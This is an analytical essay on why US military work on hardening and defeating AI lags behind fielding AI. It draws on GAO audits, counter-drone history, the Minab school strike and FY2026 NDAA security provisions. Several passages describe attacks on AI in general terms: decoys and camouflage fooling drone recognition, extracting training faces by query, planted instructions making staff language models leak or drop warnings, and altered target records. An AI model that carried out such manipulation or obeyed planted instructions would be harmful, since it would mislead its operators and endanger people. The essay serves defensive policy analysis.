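The only direct comparison of American and Chinese purchases is a 2023 CSET study, which sorted 300 American and 119 Chinese AI contracts from 2020 into the same seven uses as the earlier study. It found that the two armed forces gave similar attention to similar applications, above all autonomous vehicles and surveillance. This supports a shared pattern in fielding, but it doesn't show whether the two countries are also alike in counter-AI, because none of the seven uses is AI security. Many contracts fit none of the seven, and some of those could be for hardening AI systems.

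For hardening, the British and Chinese evidence suggests the same imbalance as the American evidence. The imbalance would be more likely to be peculiar to America if another country openly funded AI security on a scale that matched its AI purchases. Britain comes closest, but its laboratory costs less than 3 per cent as much as its four AI projects, which are themselves small.

Three countries are a small sample, however, and they are not independent. Britain develops military technology jointly with the United States, and Fedasiuk and colleagues found that the Chinese military sees the United States as both an enemy and a role model for AI. If Britain and China have partly copied American priorities, they may also have copied the neglect of hardening. Ukraine would be the best test of whether an armed force under constant attack spends differently, but it is one of the countries with no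 figures.

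## Why does counter-AI lag?

Hardening probably lags because few weapons programmes have to prove that their AI can withstand an attack, and no public disaster has forced the Pentagon to require this proof. That explanation best fits two earlier cases, in which the Pentagon was slow to protect its weapons from hackers and its troops from drones. It is harder to establish why work on defeating an opponent's AI lags, since much of that work may be secret.

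There are at least seven plausible explanations for the lag. A cause can explain the gap only if it holds back counter-AI more than it holds back the fielding of military AI, and some commonly cited causes don't meet that condition.

The former CIA official who wrote about counter-AI in The Cipher Brief gives four reasons for the lag. Attackers need only one weakness, while defenders have to guard against every attack. Few people understand both cybersecurity and machine learning. Organisations often keep AI developers and security staff in separate teams, and many senior leaders treat AI like any other computer system. These reasons are plausible, but the article's military examples are hypothetical. The author also has some stake in this explanation, having led a large technical workforce at the CIA, and calls for substantial funding for counter-AI research.

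Skilled people are in short supply, but the shortage affects the fielding of military AI too. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 40 of 48 weapons programmes had trouble hiring or keeping the staff who manage purchases. The shortage can explain counter-AI's lag only if counter-AI needs rarer skills, which is likely but hard to measure.

### Two earlier gaps

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) lists warnings since 1991 about computerised systems. But until about 2014, the Pentagon concentrated on protecting its networks and ordinary office systems, and many of its staff did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapons. Testers who attacked weapons under development between 2012 and 2017 found critical weaknesses in nearly all of them. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team made its own message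 appear on the operators' screens.

In 2014, the Pentagon began requiring operational tests of major weapons to treat cyber attacks as rigorously as other threats. From 2015, it also required new weapons to be able to keep working during a cyber attack. Congress also ordered the Pentagon to evaluate the cyber weaknesses of every weapon system by the end of 2019.

Testing increased, but the gap did not close. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that three of five weapons contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. GAO recommended that the Navy issue guidance on writing such requirements. The Navy now expects to finish it by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation. In 2026 fewer major programmes completed key cyber assessments on time than a year earlier. Only 4 of 19 middle-tier programmes had completed these assessments,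 or planned to, before moving to another acquisition route.

Counter-drone defence took a different course. During the battle for Mosul in October 2016, the Islamic State launched more than 120 drone attacks in two days, according to *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The US Army spent $302 million buying defences against small drones in 2019. That fell to around $70 million in 2020 and 2021, when attacks on American troops had become less frequent. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Army spending on countering small drones rose to $760 million.

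The Iran war brought another surge in spending. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the joint task force leading counter-drone work committed $350 million in about thirty days, although some of the equipment had not yet arrived. Tom Karako, who directs a missile defence project at CSIS, called the increased investment "dramatically overdue".

CNAS also gives much larger totals, such as $11 billion for 2018, but these include Patriot and ship-based missile interceptors that the Pentagon buys mainly for other threats. It says spending more than doubled between 2015 and 2025, but its own figures of $4.8 billion and $7.4 billion show a rise of only 54 per cent. CNAS wants the Pentagon to buy more counter-drone weapons, so it has a reason to stress past neglect. The Army's figures for small drones are a better guide to how spending rose and fell.

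### Budgets follow platforms

The Pentagon organises much of its budget around things it can buy, such as ships, aircraft and vehicles. They all need resistance to deception, so no single programme has to pay for it. If this explains the lag, it should also be hard to find sponsors for other shared needs.

Some military technologies have no clear service to lead or fund them. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) describes the Joint Fires Network, which helps commanders from different services plan and carry out strikes together. It was unclear which service would lead the work, so the Pentagon's research and engineering office had to develop the prototype itself. Officials there also recalled cases in which regional commanders wanted ready-to-use technology that no service had budgeted for.

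The same office ran a fund for experiments that would benefit several services. Army officials first thought the grants were "free money" on top of their research budget. In fiscal 2024 they learned that cuts elsewhere in that budget would offset any grant. The Pentagon proposed cancelling the fund the next year. A service has reason to refuse a grant if it has to give up part of its own research to pay for a shared need.

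Some shared qualities, such as anti-tamper technology and cyber resilience, do have budget lines, so the explanation goes too far if it means that none can. Hardening also wouldn't need a separate line if every drone programme had to pay for its own.

For cybersecurity, the lack of a requirement seems to have mattered more than the lack of a budget line. Each major weapon has a short list of capabilities it must have, which guides its design and gives testers something to measure. For years the Pentagon did not require programmes to include cyber survivability on that list. Testers told GAO that programme offices tried to avoid cyber assessments because they had no cyber requirements to meet. Today, a drone programme office with no requirement to resist decoys could use the same argument to avoid testing against them.

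### Nobody can move the money

The Pentagon's research and engineering chief, who oversees DARPA, developmental testing and now the AI office, is the obvious official to lead counter-AI, but has little control over what the military services spend. If that is why counter-AI lags, the services would also be underfunding other technologies that the chief considers important, and giving the chief more authority over their spending should help.

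Officials in the Pentagon's research office told GAO that they see only summary figures from the services' research budgets and generally have less than two weeks to review them. One official estimated that the office's data covers only 70 to 80 per cent of the services' technology projects. The office has named 14 critical technology areas, and AI was among its earlier priorities, but it has not told the services how much to invest in each. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, Congress removed the office's authority to supervise how the Pentagon allocates research money.

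GAO suggests that Congress give the office "budget certification" authority. The services would send the office their proposed research budgets early, and it would judge whether each was adequate. If it found one inadequate, a Pentagon official would have to report to Congress. The office could not move money itself, but a service would find it harder to quietly ignore a shared need.

The services oppose the idea because they expect delays, extra work and less autonomy. Army officials say the research office can already comment on their budget, and Air Force officials say the office receives more data than it has the resources to analyse. Both sides have a stake, since research officials would gain influence at the services' expense. GAO works for Congress, which would also get more information.

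The Pentagon's AI office has meanwhile closed its chief technology officer's directorate, which had more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*. An official said the closure had "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had strong technical staff, but would not explain where the directorate's people and money had gone. No published source shows that the directorate worked on hardening, so its closure is only weak evidence that the Pentagon has lost a potential owner for that work.

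The counter-drone case is the best argument against this explanation. The defence secretary put the Army in charge of the field in 2019, and in February 2020 the Army set up a joint office, which assessed 40 technologies and endorsed eight. Spending fell anyway because other priorities had become more urgent. In cybersecurity, several officials have budget certification authority, yet programmes still miss their assessments. An owner can help the Pentagon choose what to buy, but neither case suggests that appointing one is enough to secure funding.

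Certification would also be harder to use for counter-AI, because an official can't easily call a budget inadequate when nobody has agreed how much protection an AI system needs.

### Successes are hard to count

A general can report how many drones a unit has received, but not how many attacks on the drones' software failed. If the Pentagon rewards results it can count, it will favour fielding new systems over securing them against attack.

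The research office's measure of success also favours work that produces prototypes. It counts how many "transition", which normally means that a military service takes them into an established programme. GAO reports that 42 of 50 projects succeeded by that measure in fiscal 2023 and 11 of 14 in fiscal 2024. The Pentagon widened its definition in 2022 to include passing technology to industry or another agency, so a toolkit for attacking AI might now count. A red team that persuades a manager to delay a vulnerable drone has done something useful, but that work still would not count because it delivers no prototype.

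Counter-drone equipment is much easier to present to Congress than counter-AI. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that equipping a typical base with several layers of defence would cost about $74 million, plus $5 million a year for support. Equipping ten such bases would therefore cost about $740 million initially. Nobody can offer a similar estimate for protecting ten targeting models while the test methods are still under development.

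However, successful cybersecurity is just as invisible, and the Pentagon eventually acted on it, partly because tests made failures visible. Even someone who knows nothing about software can understand the problem when a hacked weapon displays a message telling its operators to insert two quarters. Film of an American drone attacking an inflatable tank could have the same effect if the Pentagon ran the test and showed it to Congress.

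Countable results may help a programme win money, but they can also mislead, and they don't ensure that the money buys the right things. CNAS found that testers often tried counter-drone prototypes against unrealistic copies of enemy drones, which gave false confidence. The Army spent more on countering small drones in 2022 but bought only 172 Coyote interceptors that year and 203 the next. Coyotes then proved the most effective counter-drone weapon during the attacks on American bases in 2023 and 2024.

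### Defeating AI requires a target

An attack designed for a particular model is easier to develop with a copy of that model, and opponents do not share theirs. This could explain a lag in defeating opponents' AI but not in hardening the Pentagon's own, because the Pentagon has much better access to the AI it buys.

Commercial models are easier to access than military ones. The Cipher Brief describes researchers who recovered recognisable faces from a facial recognition system's training data by sending it carefully chosen queries. An intelligence service cannot query an enemy drone this way, so it would have to capture one intact, steal its software or build an imitation.

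If access is the main obstacle, crude methods that work without it should spread first. This fits what outsiders can see in Ukraine, where the countermeasures are paint and decoys. But outsiders could see the same pattern even if access were no problem, because crude methods are cheap and easy to photograph, while an army that had broken a Russian recognition model would keep it secret.

Developers can also work around a lack of access. RAND's experiment showed that a substitute model can be enough, and a long war gives both sides many crashed drones to study. The Pentagon paid for counter-drone weapons even when its testers lacked realistic targets. Nobody seems to have published a case in which a project to defeat AI stalled for lack of access, so this explanation has the least evidence.

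### Defences are partial and wear out

NIST researchers warned in 2024 that existing defences were not guaranteed to remove the risk fully, The Cipher Brief notes. Managers may reasonably hesitate to buy protection that works only some of the time and that the next model version could undo. If so, most money for hardening would probably stay in research, which is where the identifiable programmes are.

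Cybersecurity has a similar maintenance problem. One weapons programme was supposed to install software fixes within 21 days of their release, but GAO found that testing a fix fully could take months. A change that only annoys email users could be catastrophic in an aircraft. Managers who retrain a targeting model face the same difficulty, because they have to check that the new version still finds real targets.

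The budget process makes the lag worse. According to GAO, it can take almost two years to get money for a newly proposed research project, and by then developers may have replaced the model it was meant to protect. But drone buyers face the same delay, and the Pentagon has responded by seeking research money that lets it buy small batches as designs change. It could fund work to harden AI models in a similarly flexible way.

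Counter-drone spending shows that the Pentagon will pay for unreliable or partial defences when it considers the threat serious enough. CBO says that no single system would fully protect a base and that all of them will need continual updates, yet the Pentagon wants $14.4 billion in mandatory funding for counter-drone defence in 2027. CNAS points out that the Pentagon has also spent $3.3 billion over ten years on lasers, microwave weapons and other directed energy systems without getting one into full operational use.

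In cybersecurity, the Pentagon accepted that it could not make any system completely secure. In some of its policies, it now aims for resilience, which means keeping the most important functions working during an attack. A resilient drone might return control to a pilot when its cameras and thermal sensor give conflicting information about a target. This safeguard would be useful even if the recognition model remained easy to fool.

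### Suppliers have little reason to look for flaws

A company that finds a weakness in its own product may have to pay to fix it, and may lose a sale to a competitor that did not look. If this explains the lag, suppliers should be expected to disclose little unless somebody makes them.

The best evidence concerns AI directly and comes from *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). It describes worksheets that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave its suppliers from 2021. The worksheets covered, among other subjects, how suppliers would prevent anyone from manipulating their models. The unit's 2022 review found that suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers and depended on the suppliers to monitor themselves.

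Toh and Ayoub work for the Brennan Center for Justice, which calls itself part think tank and part advocacy group and wants stricter rules for military AI. That is a reason to read their broader conclusions with some care. Their affiliation matters less for this finding, because it came from a Pentagon unit reviewing its own process.

Data rights add to the problem. Maven's managers had difficulties with them, and testers of one weapon system told GAO that they could not assess it fully because parts of its networks and data were proprietary. The system used the contractor's corporate networks, which the testers were not allowed to attack. The Pentagon also increasingly uses flexible contracts called "other transactions", which give suppliers more room to keep their intellectual property. Spending on these contracts rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according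 to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub cite.

But the Pentagon, as the buyer, shares the blame. Its own cybersecurity guidance, quoted by GAO, warns: "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." Some government managers also discounted bad results from cyber tests, calling the tests unrealistic because the testers had more information than an enemy would. The testers replied that a real enemy would have more time and money. In one programme, developers had fixed only 1 of 20 known weaknesses before the next test, and officials attributed this to contractor error.

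Incentives can change when failures become public. According to Toh and Ayoub, after the weapons company Anduril's drones crashed in Army and Air Force tests, the company acknowledged that it's important to find problems in controlled settings. A weakness against decoys is less obvious than a crash, so the Pentagon would have to pay someone to look for it, as DARPA does through its SABER program.

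### Secrecy hides some of the work

The lag may be partly an illusion, because the Pentagon may do much more counter-AI work than it reveals. Some of its intelligence organisations may keep their AI spending classified, and its inventories of AI systems are secret, as Toh and Ayoub observe. But this secrecy also covers the military AI it fields, so it exaggerates the gap only if the Pentagon hides a greater share of its counter-AI work than of its fielded AI. It probably does so for tools that defeat an opponent's AI.

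If secrecy also explained the gap in hardening, insiders should be less worried than outsiders. Yet two insiders, SABER's manager and the former CIA official who calls current defences "woefully inadequate", are very worried. However, both were arguing for more work in their own field, and satisfied insiders have little reason to write articles.

Weapons cybersecurity is a better test because GAO's auditors read test reports that the public could not see, and those reports made the problem look worse. A similar review of AI could turn out differently, but secrecy alone is no reason to expect the hidden evidence to be more encouraging.

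Secrecy can also cause a lag. The Pentagon typically classifies weaknesses in fielded weapons as top secret or higher. Officials who assessed those weaknesses told GAO they could not share specific findings with other programmes. Some experts said flawed designs kept appearing in new systems because the designers had never heard about the earlier failures. An AI red team that finds a way to fool one drone could face the same restrictions in trying to warn the makers of another.

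### Could the same forces close this gap?

Highly visible attacks drove a rapid increase in counter-drone spending, but the Army cut its purchases once the attacks became less frequent. Cybersecurity improved more slowly, through new requirements, mandatory tests and pressure from Congress and senior officials.

Work on defeating an opponent's AI could develop as counter-drone work did. If drones that jamming cannot stop start killing American troops, the Pentagon could respond through a task force and budget lines it already has. But that response may include little counter-AI. CNAS considers high-power microwaves, which attack a drone's electronics, the technology best able to defeat swarms, so the Pentagon could spend billions on microwaves and interceptors without learning how to deceive the drones' software.

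A crisis is less likely to prompt hardening, because a successful attack on AI may look like an ordinary fault. In one cyber test, the attackers briefly disabled a weapon system by rebooting it. The operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for the system.

Hardening therefore probably depends on rules. Congress could order the Pentagon to evaluate the AI in each weapon, as it ordered evaluations of cyber weaknesses, and the Pentagon could require new weapons to resist deception. Contracts would need to include the same requirement and a way to check that it is met. Congress has already ordered security standards for military AI, which could be a start.

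When Congress ordered the cyber evaluations in 2015, the Pentagon already had teams that could break into weapons. It is still developing equivalent teams for AI, and its operational testing office is much smaller than it was then, so a similar mandate for AI passed today could produce a lot of paperwork and few realistic attacks. Even a good rule would take time to have an effect. GAO warned in 2018 that the new cyber requirements applied mainly to new programmes, and that many years could pass before the resulting weapons reached the forces.

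## What does the lag mean for systems in service?

The lag is most dangerous where many people depend on the same AI and have no separate way to check it. This description fits targeting software such as Maven, which US commanders already use in war, better than small drones, most of which still have a pilot. Nobody has publicly shown that an enemy has fooled an American AI system in combat, so estimates of the harm rest on how people use these systems and on errors that no enemy caused.

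### Drones and autonomous vehicles

An enemy who fools a drone's recognition software can make the drone overlook a rocket launcher, attack a plywood decoy gun or, at worst, hit a friendly or civilian vehicle. Fooling a ground vehicle may only delay it, by making it stop for an obstacle that isn't there, but a delay is serious on a road under artillery fire.

Ordinary camouflage already works against some of this software. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times, says automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. This estimate comes from one developer's experience, without test conditions. There is even less public evidence about American drones, since DARPA has published no results from SABER.

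The pilot is the usual backup for AI guidance. But developers add this guidance for the last stretch of a flight largely because jamming cuts the pilot's link there, so the pilot can't step in when a decoy would fool the system.

Pentagon rules do not close that gap. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA*, a legal commentary (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), cites a congressional researcher's reading that this does not mean manual control. A person can judge the situation, launch the weapon and leave it to operate alone, so the judgement comes before the drone has met the decoy. The Pentagon can also waive its review of a weapon for an urgent military need, but it must now tell Congress within 30 days.

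Many of these drones are cheap, which limits the damage. A unit that wastes one on a dummy gun can send another, though this helps only if the second doesn't also target a dummy.

### Targeting support

An error in targeting software can misdirect many weapons at once. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in the Iran campaign to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

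An attacker could change what the sensors detect, with decoys or camouflage, or alter the records that the software combines with the imagery. Altering records is harder because it takes network access or an insider, but it does more damage because every user relies on the false record until somebody corrects it. Commanders could fire scarce missiles at empty buildings while the real launchers stay off the target list.

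Maven's public accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times notes that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. No enemy was trying to fool it in those conditions, and the software has probably improved since. Still, a system that fails in fog may also fail in smoke, which an enemy can make cheaply. The inspector general's evaluation might show how well Maven resists deception, but it is classified.

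The backup for AI targeting software looks much better than a drone's, because analysts can examine the imagery themselves and a commander decides whether to strike. Helen Toner, who leads CSET, says in SecurityWeek that people still make the crucial decisions and AI adds speed and scale. In CSET's case study, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, with 2,000 fewer people. That may weaken the backup, because those people would not be there to take over if the software failed in the middle of a war.

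### Language models for staff

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial language models to its three million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. An outsider who plants instructions in a document could make such a model drop a warning from a summary or pass on sensitive material. Information can also leak without such an attack. *‘Swarms of Killer Robots’* (2025) warns that putting the Pentagon's information into AI tools exposes it to foreign hackers and to insiders who want to leak it.

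The exposure is growing because the Pentagon is opening up its data. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which Hegseth signed on 9 January, requires anyone who refuses a data request from the AI office to justify the refusal within seven days. Access to more data makes an AI assistant more useful, but it also increases the amount of information the assistant could leak.

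There appear to be no public results from attacks on GenAI.mil, and SABER excludes language models. As a backup, readers who doubt a summary can open the original documents, but few will do so often because the summary is meant to save them that reading.

AI agents give people less chance to question an output before it is acted on. Hegseth's strategy includes a project to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). An instruction planted in the material an agent reads could then trigger an action rather than just corrupt a piece of text.

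The Cipher Brief points out that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons. That limit helps for now. The supplier can also repair a central model for all its users at once. If an enemy cuts the connection, staff lose the tool but can go back to reading the material themselves.

### Would a human catch the error?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Nobody alleges that an enemy attacked or deceived the AI, but the strike is still the best public test of the assurance that a human will catch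 the machine's errors, because a false record passed through both software and people.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes later satellite images showing dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Bloomberg's sources said the military's records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when Maven listed it as a recommended target.

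Insiders disagree about how much to blame the AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives its sources' view in the headline. Officials quoted in a New York Times article, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Bloomberg's sources later said that personnel at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

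These accounts can all be right. People kept a wrong record, and the software quickly passed it to other people who believed it. A slower process might have made the same mistake, because reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, as Semafor observes.

A reviewer is a separate check only if they look at something the AI did not use. If reviewers with fresh satellite images caught nine in ten false targets, adding them would cut the number that get through to a tenth. Reviewers who consult the same stale record as the AI catch almost none, so they add almost no protection. This matters for counter-AI because they would be just as unlikely to catch a false record that an enemy had slipped into the database.

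The time available to review each target also matters. Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. If ten teams had split them and worked round the clock, each team would have had about 14 minutes per target. The real number of teams is not public, and Central Command had reviewed targets before the campaign began, so the actual time per target could have been much longer.

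Some of the human checks may have been missing. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had dissolved its civilian protection mission under Hegseth. It is also unclear whether anyone did the optional check of the intelligence behind each target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

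One disaster does not show how often reviewers succeed, and they may have stopped many bad strikes that nobody has publicly counted. The Pentagon's inquiry might give some idea. Its findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, but the Pentagon had not published them as of 23 October.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence (reported second-hand in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026). Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps. That would probably have helped at Minab, because the maps are a separate source. It would help less against deliberate deception, because an enemy who knew of the check could try to get a missile store labelled as a school. A person should therefore investigate any mismatch rather than treat it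 as conclusive.

### One flaw, a thousand drones

A reviewer and a machine that share a bad record fail together, and so do machines that share a model.

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing, for example because of a bad battery. The army will lose about 100 drones. Losses will almost always fall between 70 and 130, and they will exceed 150 less than once in 100,000 such launches.

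Now suppose the drones are otherwise perfect but all use one recognition model, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy can exploit a flaw in it. The army would lose either no drones or, one time in ten, all 1,000, so the average loss is still 100.

The average hides what a commander cares about. If the plan needs 800 working drones to overwhelm an air defence, independent failures will practically never spoil it, while the shared flaw spoils it one time in ten. (The shared flaw isn't worse in every case. A plan that needs 950 drones would nearly always fail with independent faults and would have a 90 per cent chance with the shared one.)

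An enemy can also save the flaw for a decisive battle instead of exploiting it in small clashes. A good combat record is therefore weaker evidence that a drone's software is reliable than that its engine is.

Buying two kinds of drone with unrelated software reduces the danger of losing every drone at once. With 500 of each and a separate 10 per cent risk for each kind, the chance of losing all 1,000 falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of losing half is 18 per cent, and the average loss remains 100 drones. The army then has to test and update two models. The two flaws also have to be unrelated, which is doubtful if both suppliers trained their software on the same images.

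The army could also send the drones in ten waves of 100. It would then lose 100 drones instead of 1,000, but only if operators recognise the trick after the first wave and hold back the rest until the developers have fixed the model.

Risk is more concentrated in Maven than in any drone fleet, because Maven is one system with many users. GenAI.mil spreads the risk a little by offering models from more than one company.

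### Fielding and testing run on different calendars

SABER's 24 months began in February 2026 and end in early 2028. The Pentagon is not waiting for it.

| Date | Putting AI into service | Securing it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens to staff | Congress orders an AI security policy |
| January 2026 | Off-road driving software declared ready for units | |
| February 2026 | Maven in use against Iran | SABER begins |
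| June 2026 | | Security policy due |
| July 2026 | First demonstrations due from seven priority AI projects | |
| June 2027 | | Method for assessing AI models due |
| October 2027 | Autonomous Warfare Command due to start | |
| January 2028 | | Assessments of major AI systems due; SABER's last month |

The gap is a little smaller than it appears in the table, since SABER's red team can warn the owners of the ground vehicle long before the programme ends. It may be larger for commercial models, because Hegseth wants the newest ones in use within 30 days of release. A supplier that releases a new model every three months would get eight into service during SABER's 24 months, and testers would learn little about the eighth from testing the first.

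### The case for speed

Hegseth's argument starts with soldiers who don't have the weapon yet, since even a perfect drone can't protect them if it arrives after the battle. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said at the National War College in November 2025, Military Times reported. Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase turns out badly, while operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die because they lack what they need.

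He goes further in his AI strategy, where he expects a long race in military AI and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Department of War is to give systems to operators, collect their comments within days and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Programme managers must also use modular designs, so that another firm can replace a component without the main contractor's help.

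This case is stronger than its critics tend to allow, because fast updates also harden a system. An enemy who spends six months learning to fool a model gains nothing if the model has changed by then. Slow, careful testing of a version that can't be replaced quickly would leave troops relying on a model the enemy has time to study.

In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025), both former officials of the previous administration, make a similar case. They argue that the side which adopts AI more widely will win the race between America and China, and that fast adoption is compatible with responsible use. Their example is the project to connect the services' sensors and commanders, in which users and technical experts worked together throughout. It produced a basic working version in 18 months and reached users around the world six months later.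 They think the Pentagon's existing human oversight guards against catastrophic errors. Plumb used to run the AI office, so she is partly defending her own record. They also wrote before Minab, which makes their confidence in that oversight harder to share.

Chinese open models trail the best American ones by perhaps three to seven months, while armed forces need years to absorb the technology, according to The Cipher Brief. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told the magazine that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster. If he is right, six months of extra testing could erase the entire American lead.

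General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wants both speed and security. In a speech at Vanderbilt University in 2026, he called autonomous weapons a "key and essential part of everything we do" and urged the forces to become early adopters. He also said the government has to write better contracts that share risk with suppliers and aim for systems that are resilient as well as effective (The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*). Contracts designed for fixed hardware can delay new models and leave nobody clearly responsible for their security updates.

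Some critics accept the rush to adopt military AI but object that it neglects security. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*, Finch warns that adoption must not outpace security, although his employer sells the kind of security technology he recommends. Estes himself adds that military AI has to withstand deception and manipulation, and that consumer products adapted for war may not. Hegseth's strategy lists speed of deployment, length of update cycles, use and effect on the mission as measures of success, but not resistance to attack. He also names testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove.

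Whether field experience can replace adversarial testing depends on whom the users are facing. Ukrainian developers learn from daily encounters with an enemy who is trying to fool their systems. American units at home face no such enemy, so their feedback will be about problems like crashes and confusing menus. Fast updates can fix only the weaknesses that someone has found, and without a red team, an opponent may find the worst ones first and keep them secret.

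Swarm Forge, one of Hegseth's seven priority projects, could supply part of the answer. It is meant to pair elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". Fighting against AI includes defeating it, and a unit that practises on American drones would also find what needs hardening in them. The strategy gives no budget for the project, and the public description includes no commitment to test resistance to deception.

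### How likely must an attack be to justify a delay?

Suppose having a new system in service is worth 1 unit of military benefit a month, so a six-month delay for hardening loses 6 units. Suppose too that a successful attack on the unhardened system would do 40 units of damage, and that hardening would halve it. If the probability of the attack is p, hardening prevents 20p units of damage on average, which is more than the 6 units lost to the delay when p is above 30 per cent.

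The break-even probability is the cost of the delay divided by the loss that hardening would prevent. It moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Cost of delay | Loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| Delay lasts two months | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Hardening prevents three-quarters of the loss | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| War has begun and each month is worth 3 units | 18 | 20 | 90% |
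| A shared flaw raises the loss to 400 units | 6 | 200 | 3% |

During a war, Hegseth is usually right that the Pentagon should field a system and harden it as it goes. In peacetime, if a flaw could disable a whole fleet, even an unlikely attack justifies waiting to field the system until it is hardened. Often the Pentagon can avoid the wait, because a red team can work while the factory is still building drones. Hardening then adds expense but no delay, so it is worthwhile even if an attack is much less likely.

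Nobody has measured that probability. SABER may show how much damage an attack does once the attackers get their chance, but it can't show whether an enemy will look for the flaw, gain the necessary access and use it. The probability will also change, because the more an armed force depends on a system, the more its enemies will spend on defeating it. If reasonable guesses run from 5 to 50 per cent, the first row of the table supports both sides of the argument, and a more careful calculation won't settle it.

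### What does the law require?

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The defence secretary must make contractors follow it. When he sets the requirements, he must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of reducing security risks. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon under Hegseth to favour speed, and they urge Congress to check that the analysis of this trade-off is rigorous.

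A broader companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the act became law. The policy has to cover testing, monitoring and training, and address threats including model tampering, model theft, planted instructions and supply chain attacks.

That list omits decoys and altered inputs, such as those that make a camera misread a vehicle. The word "including" leaves room to add them, and the policy must also protect systems against "unauthorized manipulation". But an inflatable tank changes the scene in front of the camera, not anything inside the system. The Pentagon could therefore write a policy that meets every listed point and still field a drone that attacks inflatable decoys.

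Section 1513 covers poisoned data and "adversarial tampering", but it gives priority to the most capable AI systems, those of greatest interest to hackers. It too therefore favours large language models over the small recognition model aboard a cheap drone. The section set a deadline of 16 June for a progress report to Congress, but none for the framework itself.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 1507 bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing unless it gives Congress a specified certification. This protects some of the people best placed to attack AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) requires the Pentagon to add AI to its cybersecurity training by 18 December 2026, one year after the act.

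Section 1533 could matter most in the long run. A team led by the Pentagon's AI office has until June 2027 to produce a standard way of assessing AI models, including their security, and until January 2028 to assess every major system. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. GenAI.mil easily meets that threshold and Maven almost certainly does, but a drone model used by a few companies of soldiers might not. Basumallik and colleagues criticise the threshold because some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

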